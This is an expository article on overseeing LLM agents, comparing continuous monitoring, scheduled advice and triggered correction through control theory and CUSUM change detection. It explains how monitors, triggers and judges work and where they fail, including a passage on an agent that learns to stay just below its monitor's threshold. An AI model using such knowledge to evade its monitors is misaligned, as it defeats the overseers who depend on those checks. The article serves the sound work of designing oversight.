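# Triggered Correction and Continuous Oversight of AI Agents

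## Measuring, judging and correcting an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by choosing actions, such as running a command, and reading their results. Most current agents are built on a large language model (LLM). The model writes out its reasoning about the next move, issues a command and receives the output, then repeats these steps until it submits a result or runs out of budget. Overseeing an agent means watching this work and correcting it when it goes wrong.

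A person can oversee a short run by reading all of it, but this is hard with longer runs. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) describes agents that run for hundreds of steps with little or no human supervision, under simple controls such as turn limits and keyword filters. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use Claude, found that humans had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic says one likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

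An overseer can review or correct the agent on a schedule, or correct it only when a measurement indicates that it has gone off course. These approaches involve several quantities that can vary separately, so describing the choice as always-on versus sparse oversight is too simple. A single run is enough to show these quantities.

### One bug fix, with and without a correction

Repairing a reported bug in a software project is a common test for coding agents, and a typical attempt takes about thirty steps. Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, counted a median of 32 over 8,649 runs. A *step* is one round of the agent's work: it reasons, acts and sees the result. The full sequence of steps in one run is the *trajectory*. Chen and colleagues write the trajectory after *t* steps as

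$$Z_t = (O_0, R_1, A_1, O_1, \ldots, R_t, A_t, O_t),$$

where $O_0$ is the initial request and $R$, $A$ and $O$ are the reasoning, the action and the observed result at each step. Whether a run needed help is a fact about the complete trajectory. An overseer who has to decide at step *t* has only $Z_t$ to go on.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, describe a run in which an agent using DeepSeek-V3 tried to fix an issue from the open-source project Ansible. The agent wrote an incomplete patch and began to test it, but the test set-up failed several times. From step 15 to step 21, the agent kept writing and running improvised test scripts instead of working on the repair, and the run ended at step 55 without a fix.

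That is *drift*, a lasting departure from the intended goal, plan or standard of behaviour. Step 15 alone would not have counted as drift, since careful programmers test their patches. A single mistake does not count either. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes an 18-step run in which the agent spent its first four steps searching the wrong directory, then found the right one by itself and fixed the bug. A judging prompt reproduced in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) defines an error as a thought or action that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at that point and that contributed to a bad outcome. An error in this sense can be located at a single step, while drift starts at one step and continues over later ones.

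Liu and colleagues ran the same Ansible issue again under oversight. This time a set of fixed rules checked every step the agent proposed, without calling a language model. One rule fires when the agent stays in the same phase of work for more than seven steps, and at step 22 it fired. A stronger model then read the issue and the recent steps, and recommended pausing the improvised tests and changing the core logic directly. The agent followed the advice and submitted a working patch at step 33. (The two runs also differed a little before step 22, because an agent rarely takes exactly the same path twice. The pair illustrates the mechanism; it cannot measure the benefit.)

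The remaining terms all have a counterpart in this second run:

- A *measurement* is a reading taken from a step, such as a score, a probability or, here, a rule check. The *monitor* is the component that takes measurements and decides whether they call for anything more.
- The *trigger* is the rule that turns measurements into a decision to correct, here more than seven steps in one phase.
- A *judge* is a costlier reviewer, human or model, that assesses a step or a stretch of trajectory. The advising model had this role. (Liu and colleagues use "judging" for the rule check and "advising" for the model's part.)
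- A *correction*, or intervention, is anything that an overseer does to change the agent's course: advice, a block, a rollback of the last action, a handoff to someone else, or a stop.

A *false alarm* occurs when a trigger fires while the agent is on course, and a *miss* occurs when the trigger does not fire on drift or a harmful action. The *detection delay* is the number of steps, or the time, between the start of drift and the firing. A rule that fires only after more than seven steps in one phase has a built-in delay.

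### Three rates and four designs

In the corrected run, the rules were applied to every step, while the advising model ran only after an alarm. Oversight therefore has at least three rates: how often something measures the agent, how often a judge evaluates it, and how often anyone corrects it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, shows how separate measuring, judging and correcting can be. It has a mode in which an automatic check replaces human approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast yes-or-no filter checks every action outside a set presumed to be safe, and a slower check that writes out its reasoning runs only on the actions the filter flags. In a sample of real work by Anthropic's staff, the filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions.

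Measuring and judging can also happen at the same rate. *Adaptive Triggering for Bias Correction in LLM Reasoning* (Kim, Mancenido and Liu, 2026) tests one version of its system in which an LLM judge scores each step of a model's reasoning for reliance on stereotypes, and the system inserts a correction only once the accumulated score passes a threshold. Corrections are rare in that version, but every measurement requires a judge call because the judge's score is the measurement.

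Four designs cover most of what people build:

| Design | Measurement | Judge | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval of every action | Every action; the review is the measurement | Every action | When the human refuses |
| Advice every *N* steps | None, or once every *N* steps | Every *N* steps, if a model writes the advice | Every *N* steps, whatever the agent is doing |
| Cheap measurement at every step, rare correction | Every step | When the trigger fires | When the trigger fires |
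| Rare measurement | A sample of steps or runs | At most on the sample | At most on the sample |

"Sparse" and "always-on" are ambiguous labels for the rows of this table, because an agent can be measured often and corrected rarely. Approval of every action seems to be the extreme case of always-on oversight, yet it produces few corrections. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Similarly, a method that corrects rarely may be called sparse even if it measures the agent at every step, using little compute each time. Approval, scheduled advice and triggered correction all involve regularly observing the agent or acting on it. Only rare measurement reduces how often the agent is observed. Narrower terms avoid this confusion. *Continuous monitoring* means a measurement at every step, whether or not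 a correction follows. *Always-on oversight* means that a judge reviews every step, or every consequential action, in full. *Triggered correction* and *fixed-interval correction* describe only what sets off a correction.

Existing comparisons vary different columns of the table. In control theory, *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesque sampling for first order stochastic systems* (2002) compares sampling at regular times with sampling only when measurements pass certain limits. The second method still needs something to keep reading the signal to detect when it passes a limit. Statistical work on alarms compares rules for deciding when the same stream of readings justifies an alarm. Work on aircraft emergency systems compares a pilot alone with a pilot whom an automatic system can override, and work in robotics compares a robot that asks a person for help only when uncertain with one that asks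 more often.

The experiments on language models make sharper comparisons. Kim and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues, each test no correction, correction every *N* steps and triggered correction. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) compares triggered correction with none. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares two triggers, one based on the risk of failure and one based on the expected benefit of help. The Claude Code data compare human approval of each action with an automatic check. Incidents in which agents did damage show how much time was available for a correction, but they don't compare designs.

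Rare measurement gets little direct testing in this group. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, simulate it with an overseer of limited attention who watches only some of an agent's episodes. They define the overseer's burden as

$$B = \frac{W + 2I}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of episodes, $W$ the number watched and $I$ the number of interventions, so that stepping in costs twice as much as watching. Failures in unwatched episodes add nothing to $B$. That is reasonable for a measure of workload. As a measure of what oversight costs overall it would be badly misleading, because an overseer who never looked would score a perfect zero.

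### What oversight costs

A fuller account has four parts:

$$C = n_m c_m + n_j c_j + n_d h + n_x k.$$

The first term is the number of measurements times the price per measurement, and the second is the number of judge calls times the price per call. The third is the number of steps the agent spends off course before a correction, times the harm per step. The fourth is the number of needless corrections times the expected harm of each.

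Judging an agent can be orders of magnitude slower than measuring it, and more expensive. *MCAIR* (2026) reads an agent's internal activations with a probe, a small classifier that takes 0.12 to 0.18 milliseconds per reading, while an LLM judge takes one to three seconds per call. Liu and colleagues' rule checks add a few milliseconds to a run. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) had LLM judges assess every action of a 56-action run, under two settings that differed in how much context the judge saw. Both settings together cost $1.19 with a small model and $13.87 with a flagship. Liu and colleagues' coding agents cost between 4 and 78 cents per run without oversight, so a strong judge on every action can cost more than the work it reviews, though the models and tasks differ too much for an exact ratio. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure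 Detection in AI Agents* also warns that monitoring can add costs comparable to those of deploying the agent.

The delay may do no harm beyond waste. In one 100-step run that Sahoo and colleagues describe, the fix passed its tests at step 43, but the agent went on exploring for another 57 steps, using over 1.5 million tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill). Opening the wrong file is easy to reverse, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, but deleting the wrong one may be irreversible, in which case even a short delay is too long.

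Corrections can also do harm, because advice or a rollback may disrupt an agent that was doing well. Vasudev and colleagues measure the benefit with the *recovery rate*, the share of runs that would have failed but succeed under correction, and the harm with the *disruption rate*, the share that would have succeeded but fail under correction.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the account. In a run of 100 steps, the agent stays on course for the first 40, begins to drift at step 41 and stays off course until it receives a correction. Corrections always work. Each judge call adds a penalty of 1 unit, each rule check 0.01, each step off course 2 and each needless correction 5. The four designs then perform as follows.

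- **Approval of every action.** A reviewer reads all 100 actions, stops the bad one at step 41 before it runs, and wrongly refuses one harmless action.
- **Advice every ten steps.** A judge advises nine times, after steps 10 to 90. The advice after step 50 ends the drift, and the other eight pieces go to an agent that is on course.
- **Rule check at every step.** The trigger fires after step 48, and there is one false alarm elsewhere. Each firing leads to a judge call and a correction.
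- **Rare measurement.** A judge looks after steps 25 and 75 and corrects only the second time.

| Design | Measuring | Judging | Delay | Needless corrections | Total | Total if a step off course costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 0 | 100 | 0 | 5 | **105** | **105** |
| Advice every ten steps | 0 | 9 | 20 | 40 | **69** | **249** |
| Rule check at every step | 1 | 2 | 16 | 5 | **24** | **168** |
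| Rare measurement | 0 | 2 | 70 | 0 | **72** | **702** |

At the original prices, the rule check does best by a wide margin. It needs no more judge calls than rare measurement does. The hundred checks add 1 unit to the total but bring the correction 27 steps earlier, which saves 54 units, so measuring less often is not worthwhile at these prices. Scheduled advice does worse mainly because it makes eight unnecessary corrections. The figure for approval is generous because it is based on a reviewer who is as attentive at the hundredth action as at the first.

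If a step off course does 20 units of harm instead of 2, because the agent is altering a live database rather than writing another useless test script, the total for the rule check rises to 168 units. The total for approving every action stays at 105. The eight steps of delay, which hardly mattered before, now add more to the total than reviewing every action would. If the other numbers stay the same, the two designs break even when a step off course does about 12 units of harm.

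## Controlling a randomly drifting quantity with the fewest corrections

Control engineers compared scheduled and triggered correction long before language models existed, and for one simple system they can calculate exactly how much a trigger saves. In that system, a quantity that should stay at zero drifts at random. A controller can push it back to zero at any moment, but each push uses a scarce resource, such as fuel or network capacity. The controller can push at fixed times or only when the quantity has drifted too far.

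Some early feedback devices worked in the second way. In one kind of accelerometer, a pulse moved a pendulum back towards the centre whenever it strayed, and because all the pulses had the same form, adding them up gave the velocity. The theory developed more slowly because corrections at irregular times are much harder to analyse than corrections on a schedule. Åström and Bernhardsson (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, found a case simple enough to solve, and they returned to it three years later in *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesque sampling for first order stochastic systems*. They call fixed-interval correction "Riemann sampling" and correction at a threshold "Lebesgue sampling", because Riemann's definition of an integral divides the horizontal axis into pieces and Lebesgue's divides the vertical axis.

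### The factor of three

Without corrections, the quantity $x$ follows a Wiener process with unit noise, the continuous version of a coin-toss random walk. Over any $t$ seconds it moves by a random amount with mean zero and variance $t$, regardless of its earlier movements. Each correction is an impulse that returns $x$ to zero. The performance measure is the average of $x^2$ over time, which is the variance of $x$, and lower is better.

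Suppose first that the controller resets $x$ every $h$ seconds. At time $t$ after a reset the variance is $t$, so the average over one interval is

$$V_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{h}\int_0^h t\,dt = \frac{h}{2}.$$

(Åström and Bernhardsson's paper prints $1/h$ at this step, but the ratio they go on to state requires $h/2$.)

Now suppose the controller resets $x$ to zero only when $x$ reaches $+a$ or $-a$. Because $x^2$ grows by one per second on average, the mean of $x^2 - t$ stays at zero until the next reset, where $t$ is the time in seconds since the last one. At the next reset $x^2 = a^2$, so the mean time between resets is $a^2$ seconds. Doubling the threshold therefore makes corrections a quarter as frequent.

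The variance depends on where $x$ spends its time between resets. Every reset puts $x$ at zero, and every trip ends at one of the thresholds, so in the long run there is a steady flow of probability from the centre to the two edges. In a pure random walk this flow is proportional to the slope of the probability density. A constant flow means a constant slope, so the density falls in a straight line from its peak at zero to nothing at $\pm a$:

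$$f(x) = \frac{a-|x|}{a^2}, \qquad V_{\text{trig}} = 2\int_0^a x^2\,\frac{a-x}{a^2}\,dx = \frac{a^2}{6}.$$

For a fair comparison, both schemes should correct equally often on average, so $h = a^2$. The fixed schedule then has variance $h/2$, and the trigger has variance $h/6$, one third as much.

With one correction every 100 seconds, the fixed schedule gives a variance of 50, or a typical deviation of about 7. A threshold of 10 gives the same average rate of correction, but a variance of 16.7, or a typical deviation of about 4. If a variance of 50 is acceptable, the threshold can instead rise to 17.3, which reduces corrections to one every 300 seconds on average. The fixed schedule does worse because it ignores where $x$ is. In 38% of its corrections, $x$ is still within 5 of zero and hardly needs correcting, while in 32% it is already more than 10 away.

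Åström and Bernhardsson's larger ratio, 4.7, compares the trigger with a conventional periodic controller, which applies a constant push between samples instead of an impulse and has a variance of about $0.79h$. The ratio falls to three when both schemes use impulses, so most of the improvement comes from the timing. In one simulated second, the trigger kept $x$ visibly closer to zero with 73 corrections than the periodic controller did with 83.

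The ratio changes if $x$ has a tendency of its own. Let it also move at a rate $bx$. With negative $b$, the system is stable and $x$ tends to return to zero unaided. With positive $b$ it is unstable, and any deviation feeds its own growth. The average of $x^2$ now grows at a rate of $1 + 2bx^2$. Over a triggered interval with mean length $h$ this gives $a^2 = h + 2bhV$, so

$$V_{\text{trig}} = \frac{a^2/h - 1}{2b}, \qquad V_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{e^{2bh} - 1 - 2bh}{4b^2h}.$$

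Åström and Bernhardsson give a series for the mean interval at each threshold. Choosing the threshold so that corrections come once a second on average, and using impulses in both schemes, gives these values:

| System | Threshold | Variance, fixed interval | Variance, triggered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable ($b=-1$) | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 2.4 |
| Neutral ($b=0$) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 3.0 |
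| Unstable ($b=1$) | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.28 | 3.9 |

Åström and Bernhardsson's own plots, which use the conventional periodic controller, have the same pattern. The trigger helps most when the system is unstable and corrections are far apart. When corrections are very frequent, the system's stability or instability has little time to affect $x$, so the three cases nearly coincide.

### Who measures, and when

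The calculation counts only corrections. It assumes that $x$ can be read continuously, without error and without using any resources, and that each correction takes effect immediately. The fixed schedule needs only one reading per correction, to set the correction's size.

Continuous reading is the easiest of these assumptions to relax. If the controller checks $x$ only every $\delta$ seconds, Åström and Bernhardsson put the variance at

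$$V \approx a^2\left(\frac{1}{6} + \frac{5}{6}\cdot\frac{\delta}{\delta + a^2}\right).$$

The extra term is the effect of leaving $x$ at the threshold for one more checking interval before the reset, so it also indicates how much a short delay raises the variance. With a threshold of 10, checking once a second raises the variance from 16.7 to 17.5. Checking every ten seconds raises it to 24.2, which is still about half the variance under the fixed schedule.

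Counting the resources used by readings matters more. With a target variance of 50 again, the fixed schedule uses one reading and one correction every 100 seconds. Over the same period, a trigger that checks once a second uses 100 readings and, on average, a third of a correction. It saves two thirds of a correction but needs 99 more readings, so it uses fewer resources overall only if a reading takes less than about 1/150 as much as a correction. Checking every ten seconds raises that threshold to roughly 1/15.

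Control theory distinguishes schemes by what monitors the system and when. In *event-triggered control*, a sensor beside the machine reads its state continuously and sends data to the controller only when a condition holds. In *periodic event-triggered control*, the sensor checks the condition only at regular intervals. Gleizer and Mazo study this version in *Computing the sampling performance of event-triggered control* (2021) because digital hardware can run it and its pattern of messages is easier to analyse exactly. In *self-triggered control*, the sensor takes no readings between corrections. At each correction, the controller uses the latest reading and a model of the system to calculate when to measure next.

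Of these, only self-triggered control measures $x$ rarely. In the random-walk problem it becomes fixed-interval correction, because every reset returns $x$ to zero and so the calculated waiting time is always the same. The whole factor-of-three improvement therefore comes from measuring $x$ between corrections.

Gleizer and Mazo caution that most evidence that triggering saves messages comes from simulated examples, and that little is formally known about how often triggers fire. If a designer sets the checking interval to the longest interval at which ordinary periodic control still works, periodic event-triggered control is guaranteed to send no more messages than periodic control. But the triggering condition then often holds at every check, so the trigger saves no messages.

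### A minimum time between corrections

A trigger can also fire too often. In the random-walk scheme the gaps average $a^2$ seconds, but about one in eleven is shorter than a quarter of that, and they can be arbitrarily short. Some rules can even trigger infinitely many corrections in a finite time, which engineers call Zeno behaviour. Chu, Huang and Sun (2020), in *Event triggering control for dynamical systems with designable minimum inter-event time*, review a well-known rule that sends a new reading when the error since the last one becomes large relative to the current state. The allowed error shrinks to zero as the state approaches zero. Without disturbances the rule still guarantees a minimum gap, though that gap may be too short for the hardware. Several popular rules lose this guarantee under disturbances, however small.

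Designers therefore impose a minimum time between events. Chu and colleagues use a countdown that restarts after each event and triggers the next one when it reaches zero. Its speed varies with the state and the error but has an upper limit, so the designer can set the minimum gap in advance. A cooldown period after each piece of advice to an AI agent has a similar effect.

Requiring a minimum gap between corrections removes little of the benefit of triggering in the random-walk case. Henningsson and Cervin (2006), in *Event-Based Control over Networks*, point out that engineers reserve network capacity for the shortest gap, not the average one. By that measure, Åström and Bernhardsson's scheme needs infinite capacity. Henningsson and Cervin's controller does nothing for $T$ seconds after a correction and then corrects as soon as $|x|$ is at or above a threshold. They compare it with correcting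 every $T$ seconds, which has the same shortest gap. When tuned for low variance, the triggered controller has about 20% less variance than the periodic one and 62% longer gaps on average. When tuned to match the periodic controller's variance, it makes corrections every $2.8T$ on average, compared with $3T$ if there were no minimum gap.

That holds for a neutral system. In an unstable one, $x$ often runs past the threshold during the enforced wait, so the controller corrects as soon as the wait ends and behaves much like a periodic one. At equal variance its average gap falls towards $T$ as the instability grows. Unstable systems gain most from a trigger that can act immediately, and a compulsory wait removes that gain. (The usual name for triggering with a minimum gap is sporadic control, as in *Sporadic event-based control of first-order linear stochastic systems*.)

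Henningsson and Cervin also warn that triggered schemes may be more sensitive to delay than periodic ones. An unexpected delay between the sensor and the device that applies the correction can leave the system in a state that generates no further events. A periodic controller would still act at the next scheduled time.

### Where the trigger loses its advantage

Measuring performance by an average over random noise favors triggers, because the noise does not depend on the threshold. In the random-walk problem, an opponent who knew the threshold $a$ could push $x$ to just below $a$ and hold it there. The trigger would never fire, and the average of $x^2$ would be close to $a^2$ instead of $a^2/6$.

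Antunes and Hespanha (2023), in *Event-triggered control cannot improve the ℓ2 gain of h∞ optimal periodic control*, prove a general limit of this kind. In their setting a linear system moves in discrete steps under a disturbance $w$. A scheduler beside the sensors sees the state at every step and decides when to send it to a remote controller. The output $z$ combines the deviations with the control effort. The measure of performance is the gain, the smallest $\gamma$ for which

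$$\sum_t |z_t|^2 \le \gamma^2 \sum_t |w_t|^2$$

for every disturbance of finite total size. Let $\gamma_h$ be the best gain possible when the scheduler sends the state every $h$ steps. Their theorem covers any combination of scheduler and controller that meets some technical conditions, one of which is a cap on the time between messages. For each such combination there is a disturbance under which the gain is worse than $\gamma_h$ or the scheduler sends at least once every $h$ steps on average. No triggered scheme can beat the best periodic one on the guaranteed gain while always sending less often.

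In the proof, the opponent chooses the disturbance after each message by simulating how the scheduler would respond to the most damaging disturbance that a standard calculation gives. If the scheduler would send again within $h$ steps, the opponent applies that disturbance. If the scheduler would stay silent for longer, the opponent adds a small extra push that does more damage without ending the silence. Each long silence adds at least a fixed amount of damage, and after a limited number of them the gain exceeds the bound. A scheduler that keeps within the bound must therefore eventually send at least once every $h$ steps. The proof assumes that the scheduler does not react to a sufficiently small extra push, but Antunes and Hespanha think a different proof might not need this condition.

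The paper's one-dimensional example shows both outcomes. Sending at every step achieves a gain of 1.41, and sending at every second step achieves 2.02. The target was set at 1.47, which allows the output's sum of squares to be about 2.17 times the disturbance's. A scheduler that sent only when the last disturbance was larger than 0.2 let this ratio reach 2.27. A much more sensitive scheduler kept it to 1.99, but had to send at every step. The theorem doesn't rule out a benefit in ordinary conditions. For a particular disturbance met in practice, a trigger can still produce a smaller output with fewer messages, and other researchers have proved that triggering can do strictly better when the criterion is average cost under random noise.

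However, random noise alone does not guarantee an advantage. In *Time- versus event-triggered consensus of a single-integrator multi-agent system*, Meister, Aurzada and colleagues (2023) consider $N$ units that should all have the same value but drift randomly and independently. (Control theorists call the units agents, but here they are only moving points.) The error is the average squared difference between units that can communicate. Each correction brings all units to a common value at once. The fixed schedule makes a correction every $T$ seconds. Under the trigger, each unit measures only its own movement since the last correction, and the first to move by a set amount $\Delta$ sets off a correction for all of them.

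In simulation, the trigger does clearly better when there are few units. Meister and colleagues prove that, beyond some number of units, the fixed schedule does better at the same average rate of correction. In their simulations, the crossover falls between about 30 and 55 units. Changing the threshold $\Delta$ does not move the crossover, because it changes the performance measure by the same factor for both schemes.

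The cause is that the trigger reveals very little about most of the units. Any given unit is the one that sets off the correction with probability only $1/N$. For the others, the correction comes at a time $T$ that has almost nothing to do with their own positions, and their squared deviation accumulated over the interval averages about

$$\frac{E[T^2]}{2} = \frac{E[T]^2 + \operatorname{Var}(T)}{2}.$$

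A fixed interval of the same mean length gives $E[T]^2/2$. Random timing therefore adds a penalty of half the variance of $T$. The trigger partly compensates because the unit that fires is far from its starting point, but this benefit shrinks faster than the penalty as $N$ grows. The ratio of the two costs still approaches one for very large $N$, so the trigger is eventually only slightly worse in relative terms.

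Meister and Allgöwer (2023), in *Performance implications of different p-norms in level-triggered sampling*, found the same reversal without any shared goal. In their setup, one controller keeps $n$ independent quantities near zero and resets them all together. If it resets them when any single quantity reaches the threshold, the fixed schedule performs better beyond about 40 quantities in simulation. If it instead resets them when their combined distance from zero (the square root of the sum of squares) reaches a threshold, the trigger always performs better. Its variance is then $n/(n+2)$ times that of the fixed schedule, which is one third for one quantity, 0.83 for ten and 0.95 for forty. The advantage shrinks because the sum of squares of many independent quantities grows at a nearly predictable rate, so knowing the elapsed time is almost as informative as measuring the sum.

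All these results assume that messages arrive. Meister and colleagues cite earlier work on separate control loops sharing a network, in which triggering performs worse than the fixed schedule once the network loses enough messages.

### Which assumptions hold for an LLM agent

An LLM agent works in discrete steps, and a monitor can read $x$ at every one. The approximate formula suggests that reading once per step instead of continuously makes little difference if corrections are rare. When they are about a hundred steps apart, it adds 5% to the variance. Whether reading every step is worthwhile depends on the monitor. The break-even point is a reading that takes 1/150 as long as a correction. If a correction takes about as long as a judge call, the probe in *MCAIR* is far below that point, because it is thousands of times faster than a judge. A monitor that calls a judge at every step, as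 in one version of Kim and colleagues' system, is far above it.

The other assumptions are harder to meet. The controller in the derivation measures the deviation directly, so it has no false alarms or misses. An agent's deviation can only be measured through a substitute, such as the number of consecutive steps in one phase of work, and noisy readings call for a different kind of trigger. The derivation also assumes that every correction is complete and harmless. Resetting $x$ when it is near zero only wastes a correction, but unneeded advice can disrupt an agent that was on course. A correction also cannot restore a file that the agent has deleted.

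The number three depends on the noise being symmetrical and having no memory. An agent whose mistakes lead to further mistakes is closer to the unstable system, where triggered correction has a larger advantage if it acts at once but loses that advantage if it is delayed. An agent that has learned in training to stay just below its monitor's threshold is closer to the opponent in Antunes and Hespanha's proof, so the average-case saving is not guaranteed with it.

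## Deciding when noisy evidence is enough to raise an alarm

A monitor's scores for an AI agent vary by chance from step to step, so an agent on course sometimes gets a bad score and a drifting agent sometimes gets a good one. A trigger's designer has to decide how much evidence of drift is enough to raise an alarm.

E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published a solution to the factory version of this problem in 1954. A machine makes items whose measurements vary a little around a target. At some unknown moment it slips out of adjustment, and the average shifts while individual items still look ordinary. The inspector wants to notice soon afterwards without too often stopping a machine that is working properly. Walter Shewhart's control charts, introduced in the 1920s, mainly raised an alarm when one measurement was far from the average, typically by more than three standard deviations.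 They detect large shifts quickly but can miss a small, lasting shift for a long time.

### Adding up small pieces of evidence

Page's rule keeps a running total, the cumulative sum or CUSUM:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + b_t - k), \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

Here $b_t$ is the score at step $t$, with higher scores meaning worse, and $k$ is an allowance subtracted from each score. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. Designers usually set $k$ halfway between the average score while the agent is on course and the average score after the shift they want to detect, so $S_t$ tends to fall before the shift and rise after it. Without the floor at zero, a long run of low scores would push the sum far below zero, and the alarm would take longer to go off once the agent drifted.

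Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 1, and that they average 0 on course and 1 during drift. Then $k = 0.5$, and $h = 4$ is a reasonable threshold for a short example. In this invented run, the drift begins at step 5:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score $b_t$ | 0.3 | 1.4 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
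| Sum $S_t$ | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.4 | **4.2** |

The score of 1.4 at step 2 is higher than most of the scores during the drift, but the good score at step 3 cancels it. The alarm comes at step 10, five steps after the drift began. A threshold applied to one score at a time would have to be about 2.75 to raise false alarms as rarely as this CUSUM does (about once in 340 steps). The highest score here is 2.1, so that threshold would have raised no alarm. A threshold of 2 would have caught the drift at step 7, but would also raise a false alarm about every 44 steps.

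Page compared rules by their *average run length*, the mean number of items that pass before the rule calls for action. With the agent on course, it is the mean number of steps to a false alarm. With the agent off course, it is the detection delay, give or take a step. A fair comparison gives every rule the same run length on course and then looks at the delay. For normally distributed scores and about one false alarm per 1,000 steps, three simple rules compare as follows:

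| Rule | Readings to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation | Readings to detect a shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One score above 3.09 | 55 | 2.2 |
| Nine scores in a row above the on-course average | 24 | 9.1 |
| CUSUM with $k = 0.5$, $h = 5.06$ | 10.5 | 2.6 |

The nine-in-a-row rule comes from quality control and has the same form as Liu and colleagues' trigger, which fires after more than seven steps in one phase of work. The nine-in-a-row rule detects a modest shift faster than a single-score threshold does, but it cannot fire before the ninth reading. When a shift is large enough to show in almost every reading, adding up evidence brings no benefit, and the single-score threshold is slightly faster.

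### The shortest possible delay

CUSUM also has a theoretical justification. Let $f_0$ be the distribution of scores on course and $f_1$ the distribution during drift. The ratio $f_1(b)/f_0(b)$ is the factor by which a score $b$ is more likely under drift. If the readings are independent, multiplying these ratios gives the combined evidence, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For normal scores and a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations,

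$$\log\frac{f_1(b)}{f_0(b)} = \delta\left(b - \frac{\delta}{2}\right).$$

With $\delta = 1$ this is $b - 0.5$, which the rule added at each step in the example. $S_t$ is therefore the logarithm of the evidence for drift, counted from the starting step that makes that evidence strongest.

In 1971, Gary Lorden, a statistician at Caltech, introduced the criterion usually used to compare detection rules. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) traces much of his early work on the subject to collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Lorden's criterion sets a minimum average run length to a false alarm, then compares rules by their worst-case delay. *Bandwidth and Energy Efficient Decentralized Sequential Change Detection* (2012) explains that the worst case covers both the time of the change and the readings before it, which may have been as misleading as possible. Lorden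 showed that the ratio of CUSUM's delay to the best possible delay approaches one as false alarms become very rare. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal on this criterion when readings are independent. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) places his result in a more general theory. Lorden's and Moustakides's proofs both assume that the designer knows $f_0$ and $f_1$.

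The best delay is approximately

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log(\text{average run length to a false alarm})}{D}.$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $f_1$ from $f_0$, the average of $\log(f_1/f_0)$ when scores come from $f_1$. It is the average evidence that each step of drift provides. If the two distributions are the same, $D$ is zero and no rule can detect the drift.

The numerator comes from the threshold. When the agent is on course, the evidence ratio averages 1, so the chance that it grows from 1 to 1,000 before the sum falls back to zero is at most 1 in 1,000. The sum therefore needs at least 1,000 attempts on average to reach a threshold of $\log 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$. Each attempt takes at least one step, so this threshold guarantees an average of at least 1,000 steps to a false alarm. When the agent is off course, the sum climbs by $D$ per step and takes about $6.9/D$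 steps to reach the threshold.

For normal scores $D = \delta^2/2$, which gives these delays:

| Shift (standard deviations) | $D$ | Delay at one false alarm per 1,000 steps | Delay at one per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 55 | 74 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 14 | 18 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.6 |

When drift shifts a monitor's score by one standard deviation, making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by fewer than five steps. Poor measurement delays it far more, because halving the shift quadruples the delay to 55 steps, which is longer than most bug-fixing runs. If a monitor's scores separate drifting agents from healthy ones this weakly, improving the score will help more than improving the trigger.

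The formula is a little pessimistic. A more accurate calculation for normal scores shows that a threshold of 6.9 does give a delay of about 14 steps, but with only one false alarm in about 6,400 steps. Lowering the threshold to 5.06 raises the false alarm rate to one per 1,000 steps and shortens the delay to the 10.5 readings in the earlier table.

A wrong guess about the shift does more damage. If $k$ is 0.5 but drift raises the average score by only 0.25, the sum still tends to fall, and an alarm requires a chance run of bad scores. With the threshold at 5.06, this takes about 147 steps. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when LLM agents should discard stored memories, points out that most analyses of mis-specified CUSUM rules exclude this case by assuming that the sum still rises on average after the change.

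### Noisy scores at every step or a perfect check every *N* steps

The delay formula can be used to compare continuous monitoring with scheduled checks. Suppose a judge checks the agent every $N$ steps and never makes a mistake. If drift is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, the mean delay is about $N/2$. By the formula, CUSUM with a one-standard-deviation shift in scores and one false alarm per 1,000 steps has the same mean delay as a perfect check every 28 steps. At one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the equivalent interval is 37 steps. The schedule's delay also can't exceed $N$, whereas an unlucky series of scores can delay a CUSUM alarm for much longer.

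The choice then depends on whether 28 scores take less compute than one judgement. They do if a fast probe supplies the scores. If every score is a judge call, continuous monitoring uses 28 calls where one would be enough, provided that the one call is infallible.

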